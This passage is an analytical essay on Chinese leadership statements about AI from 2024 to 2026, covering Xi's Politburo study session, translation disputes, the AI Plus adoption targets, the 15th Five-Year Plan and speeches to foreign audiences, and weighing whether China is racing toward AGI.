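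Xi then lists China's advantages in AI. In 2018 he named two, data and a huge market, and in 2025 he adds a complete industrial system and plentiful situations in which to use AI (应用场景). To exploit them he asks for a system of innovation that companies lead (企业主导), with universities, institutes and users taking part. A collection of Xi's remarks on science from the Chinese Academy of Sciences shows him telling delegates from Shanghai in March 2015 to give companies the main role (主体地位) in innovation. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the novelty when it describes the 2025 remark as the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of the idea, in a country that has relied on universities and state institutes. "Lead" is a somewhat stronger word than "main role", and it matters here mainly because Xi refers to companies in general and singles out no national champion.

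The same paragraph has a sentence on planning computing infrastructure nationally and opening up data. ChinaTalk thinks this points towards the kind of mobilisation that would probably accompany a push for general intelligence. It could, but shared computing power is just as useful to a hospital group or a carmaker, and the surrounding text is about upgrading traditional industries and opening up new ones.

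In the fourth paragraph, Xi lists policy tools, including intellectual property, taxes and public spending, government procurement and access to state facilities. He wants AI taught at every stage of schooling and asks for better career support and fairer assessment of researchers. He also tells officials to 做好科技金融文章, literally "write a good essay on technology finance", an idiom for handling technology finance well. CSET translated it as writing financing "documents".

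Trivium China expected the session to bring a wave of central and local support for AI, and expected officials to waste much of it by blindly backing local favourites for fear of missing out. Xi seems to have shared this worry, asking at a conference on cities that July whether every province had to go into AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles.

### The paragraph on risk

The fifth paragraph drew the most comment. Xi says that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and also risks and challenges never met before (前所未遇). He says officials should speed up work on laws, regulations, rules for use and ethical guidelines. They should also build a system for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

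In 2018 Xi covered the subject in a few sentences at the end of a long paragraph on welfare and public administration, and national security was among his concerns. The 2025 readout does not mention national security. It refers to monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which the Chinese state also uses to deal with epidemics and industrial accidents. This context favours "safety" over "security" as the translation of 安全 more clearly than the 2018 context did. The concern appears to have broadened since then.

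Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date. He expected regulation to follow soon and thought the passage lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, then two months old. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were more reserved. They agreed that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in a text of this kind. But they found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the emergency plan that the authorities had revised two months before the session, and they thought Xi had put existing priorities "under a stronger spotlight".

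They also noticed that Xi names no particular technology and describes no scenario. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems.

ChinaTalk identified a possible source for the wording in a list of priorities that the new association circulated at the Paris AI summit in February. The list included "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. ChinaTalk concluded that the thinking of safety-minded experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, had reached the top of the Party. That is possible, but the emergency plan is a more likely source, because it is an official document and "early warning" is a common term in Chinese disaster management. Xue has lectured to the Politburo three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, so even if the wording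 came from him, it may not have come from his work on AI.

Singer's forecast of imminent regulation was only partly right. The second safety framework and the article in the Cybersecurity Law followed that autumn, but a general AI law did not. Wagner and Zhou had doubted that the signal would speed up regulation, because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans.

### An "international" public good

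Xi's last paragraph has no counterpart in 2018. He says AI can be an international public good (国际公共产品) that benefits humanity. He promises to help Global South countries build their capabilities, and wants governments to align their strategies, rules and technical standards so that a widely accepted global framework can form soon. Toner thought the space he gave to these matters was one of the two most notable things in the text. She expected the theme to persist while the United States retreated from international leadership.

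Singer read the phrase as "global public good" and traced it to a 2024 statement issued in Venice by Chinese and Western scientists. He took it as evidence that international ideas about AI safety were entering Chinese policy. ChinaTalk also thought of the Venice statement but gave two reasons for caution. The scientists had meant that AI *safety* is a public good, because every country gains when any one prevents a disaster, while Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself. Xi also said "international" (国际) rather than "global" (全球).

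The Chinese text supports ChinaTalk on both points. The official English version added the word "global" and dropped "can be", so Xi appears to declare that AI is already a public good. ChinaTalk also suggests that "international" hints at good deals for countries willing to work with China. That is a lot to infer from one adjective, though it suits a paragraph about spreading technology to poorer countries. ChinaTalk's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which a developer in Indonesia can download and build on. The wording is less informative about whether China wants to write the rules. CSIS's introduction describes Xi as "striving to set global standards", but the sentence in the readout is about all parties coordinating their standards.

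### "Superiority" and "the initiative"

The second paragraph opens with the sentence that matters most to the question of a race: 人工智能领域要占领先机、赢得优势，必须在基础理论、方法、工具等方面取得突破. The three translations differ on its first half and on several other phrases.

| Chinese | CSET | CSIS | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| 占领先机、赢得优势 | "seize this critical moment and win superiority" | "take the lead and gain an advantage" | "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge" |
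| 牢牢掌握……主动权 | "firmly grasp the initiative" | "firmly grasp the initiative" | "firmly maintain the initiative" |
| 短板弱项 | sentence missing | "shortcomings and weaknesses" | "deficiencies and weaknesses" |
| 国际公共产品 | "international public good" | "international public good" | "global public good" |

占领 means "to occupy", and 先机 means the opening that goes to whoever moves early. 赢得 means "to win", and 优势 means an advantage of any size. Chinese has no articles, so 优势 can mean either "an advantage" or "the advantage".

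From CSET's version, a reader could reasonably infer that Xi wants dominance and thinks the present moment decides who gets it. "Superiority" is a possible translation of 优势, especially in military writing. But CSET translates the same word as "advantages" in the readout's opening paragraph, where Xi wants to make full use of the 优势 of the new whole-nation system. "Critical moment" loses the idea of being early and hints that the chance may not return. CSIS's version suggests a wish to be first, without claiming how much being first is worth. Xinhua's version resembles ordinary corporate language. Its "competitive" is an addition, since the word for competition, 竞争, does not appear in the Chinese readout. CSIS's version is the best of the three, though "take the lead" is a little strong for 先机.

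Xi had used the phrase before he applied it to AI. A Shanghai news site quotes him using the same eight characters in the city on 24 May 2014, about science and technology as a whole. He said that whoever takes innovation by the nose, like an ox, and plays it well as an opening move can 占领先机、赢得优势 ("seize the opening and win the advantage"). In April 2015, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences collection, he told an audience of model workers that a country's chances of seizing the opening and winning the initiative depended increasingly on how skilled its workers were. Since Xi has used almost the same phrase about workforce skills, its use for AI is weak evidence that he has a special theory about AI.

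Xi may still mean what he says when he uses a stock phrase, and other remarks in the collection show that he takes being early seriously. In January 2016 he told provincial and ministerial chiefs that the first industrial revolution made Britain the dominant power. He said the United States then seized the second, overtook Britain and has been first in the world ever since, because it led these revolutions and profited most from them. That May he warned scientists that a country which failed to adapt could miss "an entire era" (整整一个时代). At both AI sessions he said that AI was leading a new revolution of this kind, so he presumably thinks the stakes are very high.

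This is probably the best textual argument that Xi holds something like a winner-take-all view, but it has two weaknesses. Britain lost its position in Xi's own account, so the advantage is long-lasting but not permanent. And an industrial revolution in his sense consists of many technologies spreading through an economy over decades, which is very different from one laboratory reaching AGI a few months before the others.

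In the collection, Xi also uses 主动权, "the initiative", in two senses. In January 2016 he said it belonged to whoever took the first step in innovation. In April 2016 he spoke of holding the initiative over the development of "our country's internet" (我国互联网发展主动权), by which he meant mastering core technology. He compared a large company that depends on foreign components to a fine house on someone else's foundations. In the 2025 readout Xi mentions the initiative directly after the gaps and directly before the chips, which favours the second, defensive sense. It is unclear whether China already has the initiative, since 掌握 can mean either taking hold of something or keeping hold of it, though "maintain" in the official English implies that it does.

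In 2018 the aim was to gain the initiative in "global science and technology competition", in DigiChina's translation. In 2025 it was to gain the initiative in AI "development and governance". This change in the readout is small, and it does not show that Xi had become less openly competitive as American pressure grew. A state broadcaster's commentary on zgm.cn, published after Xi's visit to Shanghai on 29 April, repeated the 2018 sentence, including the reference to competition, so the older line still stood.

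### Four readings of the race

Toner noted that the readout doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents or general-purpose AI, or any of the terms that dominate discussion in Silicon Valley, such as AGI and superintelligence. It also names no country or company. Xi comes closest to discussing the events of the previous three years when he refers to the "rapid evolution" of a new generation of AI technology. Toner found the text remarkably consistent with earlier Party statements, given how much the technology had changed. This is the easiest of the specialists' claims to check, and it is correct. She allowed that the leaders might be keeping the newer subjects out of public view or might not think them central.

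Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, focused on what the readout does contain. Its headline covers self-reliance, applications, and healthy and orderly development. Applications are the aim behind the AI Plus programme. Loke argued that China sees its competition with the United States as one it can win through the adoption of AI, "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". She pointed out that since ChatGPT the government had worked on markets, computing power and data for everyone, and had not put its main resources into a few chosen AGI companies. In her view, DeepSeek's success had not changed this strategy.

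The readout supports Loke's claim that China gives priority to using AI. ChinaTalk noticed the same emphasis when it compared the headline with the 2018 text, where similar phrases about meeting needs appeared much further down. But the wording does not support Loke's claim about how China expects to win. The only sentence about gaining an advantage makes it depend on breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, which is work for researchers. Applications come a paragraph later, among the things China already does well. Xi appears to want both breakthroughs and applications, and he does not say which would decide a contest with the United States.

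Paul Triolo of the Asia Society concluded that, for Xi and the Politburo, it was "game on for AI supremacy". He wrote that Chinese leaders were increasingly worried about US controls and had a growing sense that Washington meant to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against China. In his view, the passage on chips responded directly to what they probably saw as an existential threat from falling behind.

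Much of this rests on Triolo's knowledge of the people and the politics, and we can't confirm or refute it from the readout, since a Politburo that feared an American dash for AGI would have little reason to tell Xinhua. The admission of weakness and the call for a concentrated effort on chips do fit his account of anxious leaders. But they don't establish "supremacy", a stronger word even than CSET's "superiority", because a government that only wanted to escape dependence would give the same orders about chips. Triolo's argument doesn't need the word, because a country that believes its rival is racing for a decisive advantage has good reason to hurry, whether or not it wants such an advantage for itself.

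Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute discussed the phrase that CSET translates as "paradigm shift". She had found it in a *People's Daily* article that March, used once in the grand sense that AI companies give it and once to describe upgrading traditional industries. Costigan rejected the common assumption that the Party would never allow an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence. She thought policymakers seemed "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided that it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

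Her reading has the least support in the readout. The phrase 科研范式变革 refers to changing how scientists do research, for example by having AI design experiments. Tacit support is also very hard to distinguish from lack of interest when the evidence for both is silence. But the text doesn't rule out AGI or limit how capable systems may become, and it includes an explicit demand that AI be useful and controllable. Costigan's view is a reasonable guess about what officials would do if a Chinese company came close to AGI.

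ChinaTalk called the session "a continuation of ambiguity" on whether China was racing towards AGI, but thought the emphasis on applications ruled out any single technological goal. On that reading, the session lacks one of the markers of a race set out in the first section, a named decisive technology. The other markers are also missing or weak. Xi promises no permanent advantage, sets no deadline, and adds safety conditions that a government in a race would drop. He does concentrate resources, but on chips and basic software, which every AI developer in China needs. The text fits a government that is catching up and would like to lead.

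### The visit to the Shanghai incubator

On 29 April, four days after the session, Xi visited the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center with Cai Qi, a member of the Standing Committee, and He Lifeng, a vice-premier. Foundation models are the large, general models behind products such as chatbots. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center* (2025), the centre was China's first incubator dedicated to such models. It opened in September 2023 with 21 companies and had more than a hundred by the time of Xi's visit.

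Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai, stresses building globally influential sci-tech innovation hub* (2025) is the fullest official account in English of Xi's Shanghai visit. Xi watched a video about the city's AI industry, looked at products and heard a briefing from the companies. He said AI was "entering a phase of explosive growth". He asked about market trends and tried on smart glasses in a showroom with AI toys and musical instruments. He repeated most of the advantages he had listed to the Politburo and called for more products that were safe and reliable.

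He also urged Shanghai to take the lead in every aspect of AI development and governance. Xi was asking one city to set an example for other regions, though the remark can sound like a national ambition to lead the world when quoted alone. A Shanghai newspaper's editorial on the visit said that AI had become the focus of competition among the great powers (大国竞争的焦点). Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) quoted Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua, on China's ability to grow through AI "despite external pressure and technological blockades". Neither phrase is among Xi's reported remarks that day.

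Xi's reported praise for the city on 29 April included its success in building an industry around large models. The readout of 25 April, written by the same news agency, did not mention large models at all. This is probably because a readout of a study session covers general principles, while a report of a factory or laboratory visit has room for specifics. The difference weakens any argument based on what the readout omits, including the argument that Xi had no interest in AGI because he did not mention it.

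On the third floor Xi joined young researchers and entrepreneurs discussing "the autonomous evolution of next-generation intelligent agents", meaning AI systems that act on their own and improve themselves. Such self-improvement is central to the winner-take-all argument. According to Xinhua, the participants told Xi about their research and he took a keen interest. In the remarks it reports, he said that AI was a young people's industry and spoke of young people's duty to love and serve the country.

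## The drive to apply AI, from the 2025 Government Work Report to the 15th Five-Year Plan

Most of what the Chinese government has published on AI since early 2025 is about getting the rest of the economy to use it. The programme for this is called AI Plus (人工智能+). The plus sign stands for wherever officials want AI used, such as factories, farms, clinics or government offices. Premier Li Qiang launched it in his work report of March 2024. Two years later it had numerical targets, a lead agency and a chapter in the national plan.

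Leaders call the approach "application-oriented" (应用导向), as Xi did at the April 2025 study session. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments*, a summary by a research firm, translates this as "prioritise real-world applications", which makes application sound as if it competes with research. The word 导向 is closer to "guidance". The State Council later explained that new research should support new uses, and demand for new uses should drive research. An official who puts application first may still want the best model in the world, but he judges AI by what it does in a steel mill or a hospital and expects users to show researchers which problems are worth solving.

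### March 2025: large models for factories and phones

On 5 March 2025 Li presented his *Report on the Work of the Government* (2025) to the legislature. It has one short paragraph on AI, under a heading about the digital economy. He promised to continue AI Plus, to combine digital technology with China's strengths in manufacturing and its huge market, and to support the wide use of large models. The products he named included connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, intelligent robots and equipment for smart factories.

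Li set no target for AI. The nearest figure in the report is for the "core industries" of the digital economy, which made up about 10 per cent of GDP in 2024. He listed embodied AI separately, with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, as an industry of the future. He used the language of national mobilisation, including the new whole-nation system, only in a passage on science, where he spoke of core technologies in general. He didn't mention AGI in any of these passages.

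Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the group that drafted the report, gave the reasoning in China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. The government would promote AI in industry, farming and services to raise productivity, and would support models built for specialised uses. Chen also noted that global markets were reassessing Chinese assets, partly because of AI. The drafters were evidently thinking about investor confidence in the weeks after DeepSeek's success.

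### August 2025: over 70 per cent by 2027

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set the numerical targets for AI Plus. It is an "opinions" (意见) document, a type that tells ministries and provinces what to achieve and leaves much of the method to them. The cabinet approved it on 31 July, according to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. It is dated 21 August and was published on 26 August.

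The State Council names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its examples include AI-driven crop breeding, virtual teachers, health assistants for everyone and help with disaster rescue. It sets three dates:

- By 2027, AI should be deeply integrated with the six fields, and the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70 per cent.
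- By 2030, that rate should exceed 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

All three dates are deadlines for the use of AI, and the State Council sets no deadline for Chinese models to reach a given level of ability.

The document also calls for better models, listing them among eight supporting tasks. It urges research into basic theory, several technical routes and new model architectures, as well as AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, in which great numbers of chips work as one machine. The Chinese text never mentions AGI. The safety risks it lists include opaque models, invented answers and algorithmic discrimination, but not loss of control. It repeats Xi's April formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

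The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was put in charge of coordinating this work, and other ministries wrote plans for their own sectors. An energy plan, which CSET (2025) calls a spinoff, would have AI predict equipment failures and take over dangerous work in coal mines. On 25 December 2025 eight agencies, led by the industry ministry, completed *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), and the ministry posted it on 7 January. In CSET's translation, it includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy.

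### What the percentages count

The State Council doesn't define its adoption rate, which could be a share of people, households, companies or devices. The Chinese word, 普及率, means how widespread something is. CSET translates it as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, though the Chinese word is the same for both dates.

The choice of definition matters because the State Council counts AI phones, connected cars, smart home devices and wearables among its new-generation devices. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, where 75 own a recent phone with a built-in assistant and 15 use AI in their jobs, adoption would be 75 per cent if measured by ownership and 15 per cent if measured by use at work. Under the looser definition, the national rate would rise as people replaced old phones, whether or not anyone's work changed.

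Local governments have promised to move faster than the national schedule. Chongqing's government issued an AI Plus plan in December 2025 and added a target for 2030 in the *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026).

| Adoption target | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council, for the whole country | none | over 70% | over 90% |
| Chongqing | over 70% | over 80% | over 90% |

Chongqing may well be ahead of other places. But a city can easily promise a loosely defined rate, and officials whose superiors judge them by it have good reason to count generously.

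The other official measure, the share of GDP from core digital industries, has a firmer statistical basis but doesn't track how widely AI is used. Li reported that it passed 10.5 per cent in 2025, and the target in the new five-year plan is 12.5 per cent. These industries include telecommunications, chips and software, which would be large without AI. A chip factory adds to the figure even if it exports everything it makes, while a hospital that uses AI to treat more patients adds to it only through the equipment and services it buys.

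### October 2025 and March 2026: the national plan

The Central Committee endorsed AI Plus at its Fourth Plenum in October 2025, in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan. It asked officials to advance the programme "across the board", use AI to change how scientists work, and apply it in industry, culture, public welfare and social governance. It also called for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology, and for stronger governance. The recommendations gave no figures for AI and did not mention AGI.

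The Central Committee used its most urgent language for other technologies, calling for "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end equipment, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on this list, although AI depends on the chips and software that are. These are the priorities one would expect of leaders worried about losing foreign supplies. If they had expected one model to settle the contest, they would probably have named AI itself.

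On 5 March 2026 Li delivered the next *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), with a longer passage on AI under the heading of a "smart economy". He promised faster adoption of AI devices and agents, large-scale commercial use in key sectors and support for open-source communities. He also announced new projects to build "hyper-scale" computing clusters and coordinate them with the electricity supply. The passage ends with one sentence on improving AI governance. In his review of the past year, Li said that China had led the way in developing and applying AI, a far more confident claim than Xi's remarks about gaps eleven months earlier. Premiers usually tell the legislature about successes, so the change of tone is weak evidence that the leaders thought the gaps had closed.

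The legislature adopted the full plan that month. Three of its chapters, on digital China, deal mainly with AI. One covers computing power, models and data, another AI Plus, and the third rules. The plan calls on officials to "seize the high ground" (抢占制高点) in the industrial application of AI. Xi used the same phrase for future industries in January 2026, but here it refers to using AI.

The plan's chapter on computing power, models and data includes the only mention of AGI in these five texts. After encouraging work on agents, embodied AI and other techniques, the chapter adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths for the development of AGI". The Party's 2024 study guide had used 通用人工智能 (AGI) for large models already on the market. In the plan, the term probably refers to something more ambitious, because the next sentence uses a separate term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models.

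But "explore" (探索) is a weak verb. Chinese planners use it for things they want someone to look into, and the same plan uses it for giving schoolchildren spring and autumn holidays. The plan attaches no date, budget or institution to the AGI clause. For the largest computing clusters it uses 论证建设, which means studying the case for building them and is more cautious than Li's promise of new projects. The AGI clause establishes that the state accepts AGI as a research aim. This would fit an early stage of a race for AGI, but it would fit equally well with planners wanting to cover every promising line of research.

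The chapter on rules calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life cycle, filing algorithms with regulators and carrying out safety assessments. As in Xi's April remarks, the push to develop AI comes with safety conditions.

### Why the leaders want wide use

Li set out the economic problem in his 2026 report. The economy grew by an average of 5.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, and the government aimed for 4.5 to 5 per cent in 2026. Its long-range goal is to double 2020 GDP per person by 2035. If the population stays roughly stable, meeting that goal will require growth of about 4.4 per cent a year from 2026 to 2035.

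Because China is ageing, this growth can't come from extra workers and has to come from higher output per worker. China has begun to raise its retirement age, and the new plan has a target for nursing beds. The leaders are looking to AI for part of the growth. In China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry, called AI "a key variable" for economic growth. The State Council wants AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers.

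The leaders also believe that China is well placed to use AI. The State Council repeats the advantages that Xi listed in April, such as abundant data and a complete industrial system. Li points out that Chinese manufacturing has led the world in value added for 16 years. An AI system that cuts factory waste by a few per cent is worth more in a country with more factories. China is weak in the most advanced chips, and competing on application lets it use its strengths while it works on that weakness.

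A country can gain more from using a weaker model widely than from using the best model narrowly. Suppose one country has the best model, which raises output by 12 per cent wherever people use it, but only a tenth of the economy does. The whole economy gains 1.2 per cent. A second country has a model that adds only 8 per cent, but half of its economy uses it. It gains 4 per cent, more than three times as much.

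This depends on the gap between the models staying modest. A model that fails a little too often is useless for some tasks, and the second country would gain nothing there. The larger objection is the winner-take-all argument. If the best model also speeds up AI research, its 12 per cent could become 30 and then 100, and the first country could spread it through the economy later. Someone who expects this should put the best model first, while expecting rivals to catch up within a year is a reason to put use first. The leaders' texts on AI Plus don't discuss the choice, but they set out plans as if the gaps will stay manageable.

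One difficulty for the economic case is that AI could worsen an existing imbalance by helping factories produce more. Li told the legislature that "the imbalance between strong supply and weak demand is acute". The State Council's answer is to include consumption among the six fields, so that people will buy AI devices, digital companions and better services. It's doubtful whether new gadgets can persuade households to spend much more when they are worried about their incomes and property.

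Jobs are the other difficulty. Li wants more than 12 million new urban jobs in 2026 and admits that people find it harder to get work. MLex's *China pledges to harness AI for job creation in 2026 policy agenda* (2026) reports his promise to address AI's effects on employment and use AI to create jobs. The State Council asks officials to assess AI's risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create work. It does not say how, and the quickest productivity gains may come from replacing workers.

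### The same chips, used twice

Wide use of AI and frontier research need many of the same chips. A Chinese company with 100,000 chips might use 70,000 to answer requests from customers such as hospitals and carmakers. If its researchers wanted 60,000 for six months to train a more capable model, the company would be 30,000 short. It could turn away more than two-fifths of its customers' requests, or train on the 30,000 spare chips, which would take about a year.

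Serving customers can also pay for research. If each chip used for this earns 5 yuan an hour after running costs, 70,000 chips earn about 3.1 billion yuan a year. At 150,000 yuan per chip, that would buy about 20,000 more, or two-thirds of the shortage.

Research can also make more computing available for use. If the new model answers the same requests with half the computing, it frees 35,000 chips, more than the company's original shortage.

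In the United States, a company with money can usually buy more chips if it is willing to wait. American export controls deny Chinese companies much of this option, and domestic factories don't yet make up the difference. China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, wrote in August that China's supply of computing power was still insufficient. When the number of chips is fixed, revenue from customers helps research less, and using a chip to serve a hospital more clearly takes it away from training a model. More efficient methods of training and running models still help both research and customer service, which is a good reason for the State Council to ask for them.

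### Xi's question to the provinces

At the Central Urban Work Conference in July 2025, Xi asked whether every province had to go into AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He was complaining that officials kept proposing the same few kinds of project.

One would not expect this from a leader who thought a few months would decide the contest. Such a leader would probably accept a good deal of waste, since some idle data centres would matter little compared with coming second for ever, and would be unlikely to discourage thirty-odd provincial governments that were eager to build.

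However, a leader who saw AI as a race might ask the same question, because telling most provinces to stay out would help concentrate scarce chips. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of closely connected advanced chips. If every province bought a few thousand, the country could have plenty of computing power and nowhere to train its best model. The five-year plan is compatible with this reasoning, because it speeds up the building of clusters at national hubs and allows other suitable regions to develop computing power "moderately" (适度) where users need quick responses.

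Thrift is the more likely motive. Xi's complaint also covered electric cars, and hardly anyone thinks the first country to perfect them wins permanently. Duplicated factories and price wars were a general worry in 2025. Li promised to deal with "rat race competition" in both his 2025 and 2026 reports, and in the second he also promised tighter rules on how local governments attract investment. Xi's question is therefore modest evidence against a sprint, and it had limited effect on the provinces. Chongqing published its accelerated adoption targets five months later, and in July 2026 it set a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for its core AI industry by 2030. In January 2026, Xi again warned officials against following fashion.

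### Is application an alternative to racing?

Kristy Loke's view that China hopes to win through adoption has more support in the AI Plus texts than in the April readout. The AI Plus texts measure success by how much AI is used, and they set out no path to a decisive system.

Support for open-source AI is stronger evidence. Li praised Chinese models for leading the global open-source ecosystem. The State Council wants universities to give students course credit for open-source work, and Ke promised to provide high-performance open models to the world. A government that believed the best model would bring a lasting advantage would want to keep it at home. But open release also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and goodwill while giving away little that rivals don't already have. The leaders could reverse the policy if a Chinese company moved clearly ahead, so it is better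 evidence of their view of today's models than of their view of AGI.

Applying AI can itself be a way of competing. China Electronics News wrote that the global contest had moved from model performance to whole industrial ecosystems, and that AI Plus was a practical necessity for winning the initiative. The plan's language about the "high ground" of application expresses the same idea. The aim in this race is to spread AI through the economy first, and others could catch up later. MLex wrote that Beijing "races for global AI supremacy", but that is its reporters' phrase, and Li names no rival in his passage on AI.

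The leaders still want frontier work. Chen Jie, a vice-mayor of Shanghai, told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that the city would seek breakthroughs in cutting-edge models and chips and apply AI more widely. The State Council and the plan also pair frontier work with wider use. Most of what AI Plus pays for, including chips, clusters, data and trained engineers, would also be useful in a sprint to build frontier models, and the government could later shift many of these resources from factories to training a single model.

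The best test would be how scarce chips are divided between training frontier models and serving users, and how that division changes when the two conflict. None of the five texts gives the division or says who would decide it. Companies own many of the chips and make their own choices between customers and research.

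## Speeches to foreign audiences, 2024–2025

At home, China's leaders treat the shortage of advanced chips as a reason to build up domestic supply. In speeches to foreign audiences, they talk about the governments causing the shortage, though they seldom name one. They also describe the rivalry over AI itself, which the domestic texts of 2024 and 2025 mostly leave out.

### Shanghai, July 2024

Li Qiang opened Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (WAIC) on 4 July 2024, two weeks before the Third Plenum adopted its clause on AI safety. His guests included the president of Brazil's supreme court and Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who heads the BRICS development bank. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the readout as *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024).

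Li suggested that countries do research together and allow "free trade in equipment". He also said they should create an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development" and help poorer countries take part. He called for shared rules and technical standards to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

In trade policy, "non-discriminatory" means treating all trading partners alike. American chip controls are stricter for China than for most countries, and the United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The readout mentions neither restriction, so a Brazilian judge could agree with every sentence without taking sides. Li's list of AI's problems covers law, security, employment and ethics, but not competition between countries.

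### Lima and Rio, November 2024

On 16 November 2024 Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, during a summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both reported agreement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the contrast with AI explicit, using the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

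The White House also reported that the two leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The Chinese readout omitted both points, but a ministry spokesperson included them a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). As with Xi's remarks on future industries, the first official text left out some of what China was willing to say about risk.

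Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to an AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything. A reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul which ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan declined to explain the change, saying only that there had been no such agreement when the presidents met in California a year earlier. GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also describes months of reported resistance.

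The statement is one sentence long, and the governments published no definitions or means of checking compliance. If an AI system detected incoming missiles, recommended a strike and left an officer five minutes to approve it, the system would satisfy the wording because a human makes the decision, although the officer might have little real choice. The statement also leaves both countries free to build AI as fast as they like. It is good evidence that Xi accepts a limit on one use of AI, but very little evidence about whether he thinks the first country to build the most powerful system takes everything.

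Xi also complained about export controls in Lima. He said "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should do, and that countries should not stretch the idea of national security, "still less use it as a pretext" for containing others. In the first Chinese readout, this remark is about countries in general, while the spokesperson's version names the United States. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought this part of the readout stayed close to Beijing's standard talking points.

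Two days later, at the G20 summit of large economies in Rio de Janeiro, he spoke about reforming international institutions. AI came up in the fourth of his five main points, between trade and the environment. In the official English text, *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* (Xi, 2024), he asked governments to make sure that AI was "not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (富国和富人的游戏). *Xi Jinping Positions China as a Reliable Partner for the Global South* (Ma, 2024), a commentary from the G20 Research Group, describes the speech as part of a wider effort to win over developing countries. Xi had already made much the same complaint to those countries about trade and debt, and here he applied it to AI.

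### Davos and Paris, early 2025

Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. In his prepared speech, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), he mentioned AI only in passing, as a flourishing technology and as one of the areas where the gap between rich and poor countries is widening. He said much more in answer to a question about how AI could serve humanity. The official summary of his answer, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), is on the website of the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai.

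Ding said that China was developing AI mainly to change its economy, modernise the country and give its people a better life. He said it would not "blindly follow others' practices or engage in excessive international competition". He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to accelerate unless the brakes work. He warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role, citing its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

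Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) took his unspoken message to be that China is not the United States. Ding came closer than any other leader in this period to telling foreigners that China was not racing. But the word "excessive" leaves room for a good deal of competition, and the text is an edited summary, so one adjective is weak evidence. Three months later Xi told the Politburo that China had to achieve breakthroughs in AI to seize the opening and win an advantage.

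The vice-premier Zhang Guoqing attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 as Xi's special representative. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he said that China would work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements" and invited foreign developers to a conference in Shanghai. The article quotes no remark of his about rivalry.

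China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard". On 13 February, two days after Vance spoke, the state press article *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025) listed 58 signatory countries and contrasted Vance's "America first" approach with China's offer to share. Cao did not mention that Britain had also declined to sign.

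### Shanghai and Gyeongju, 2025

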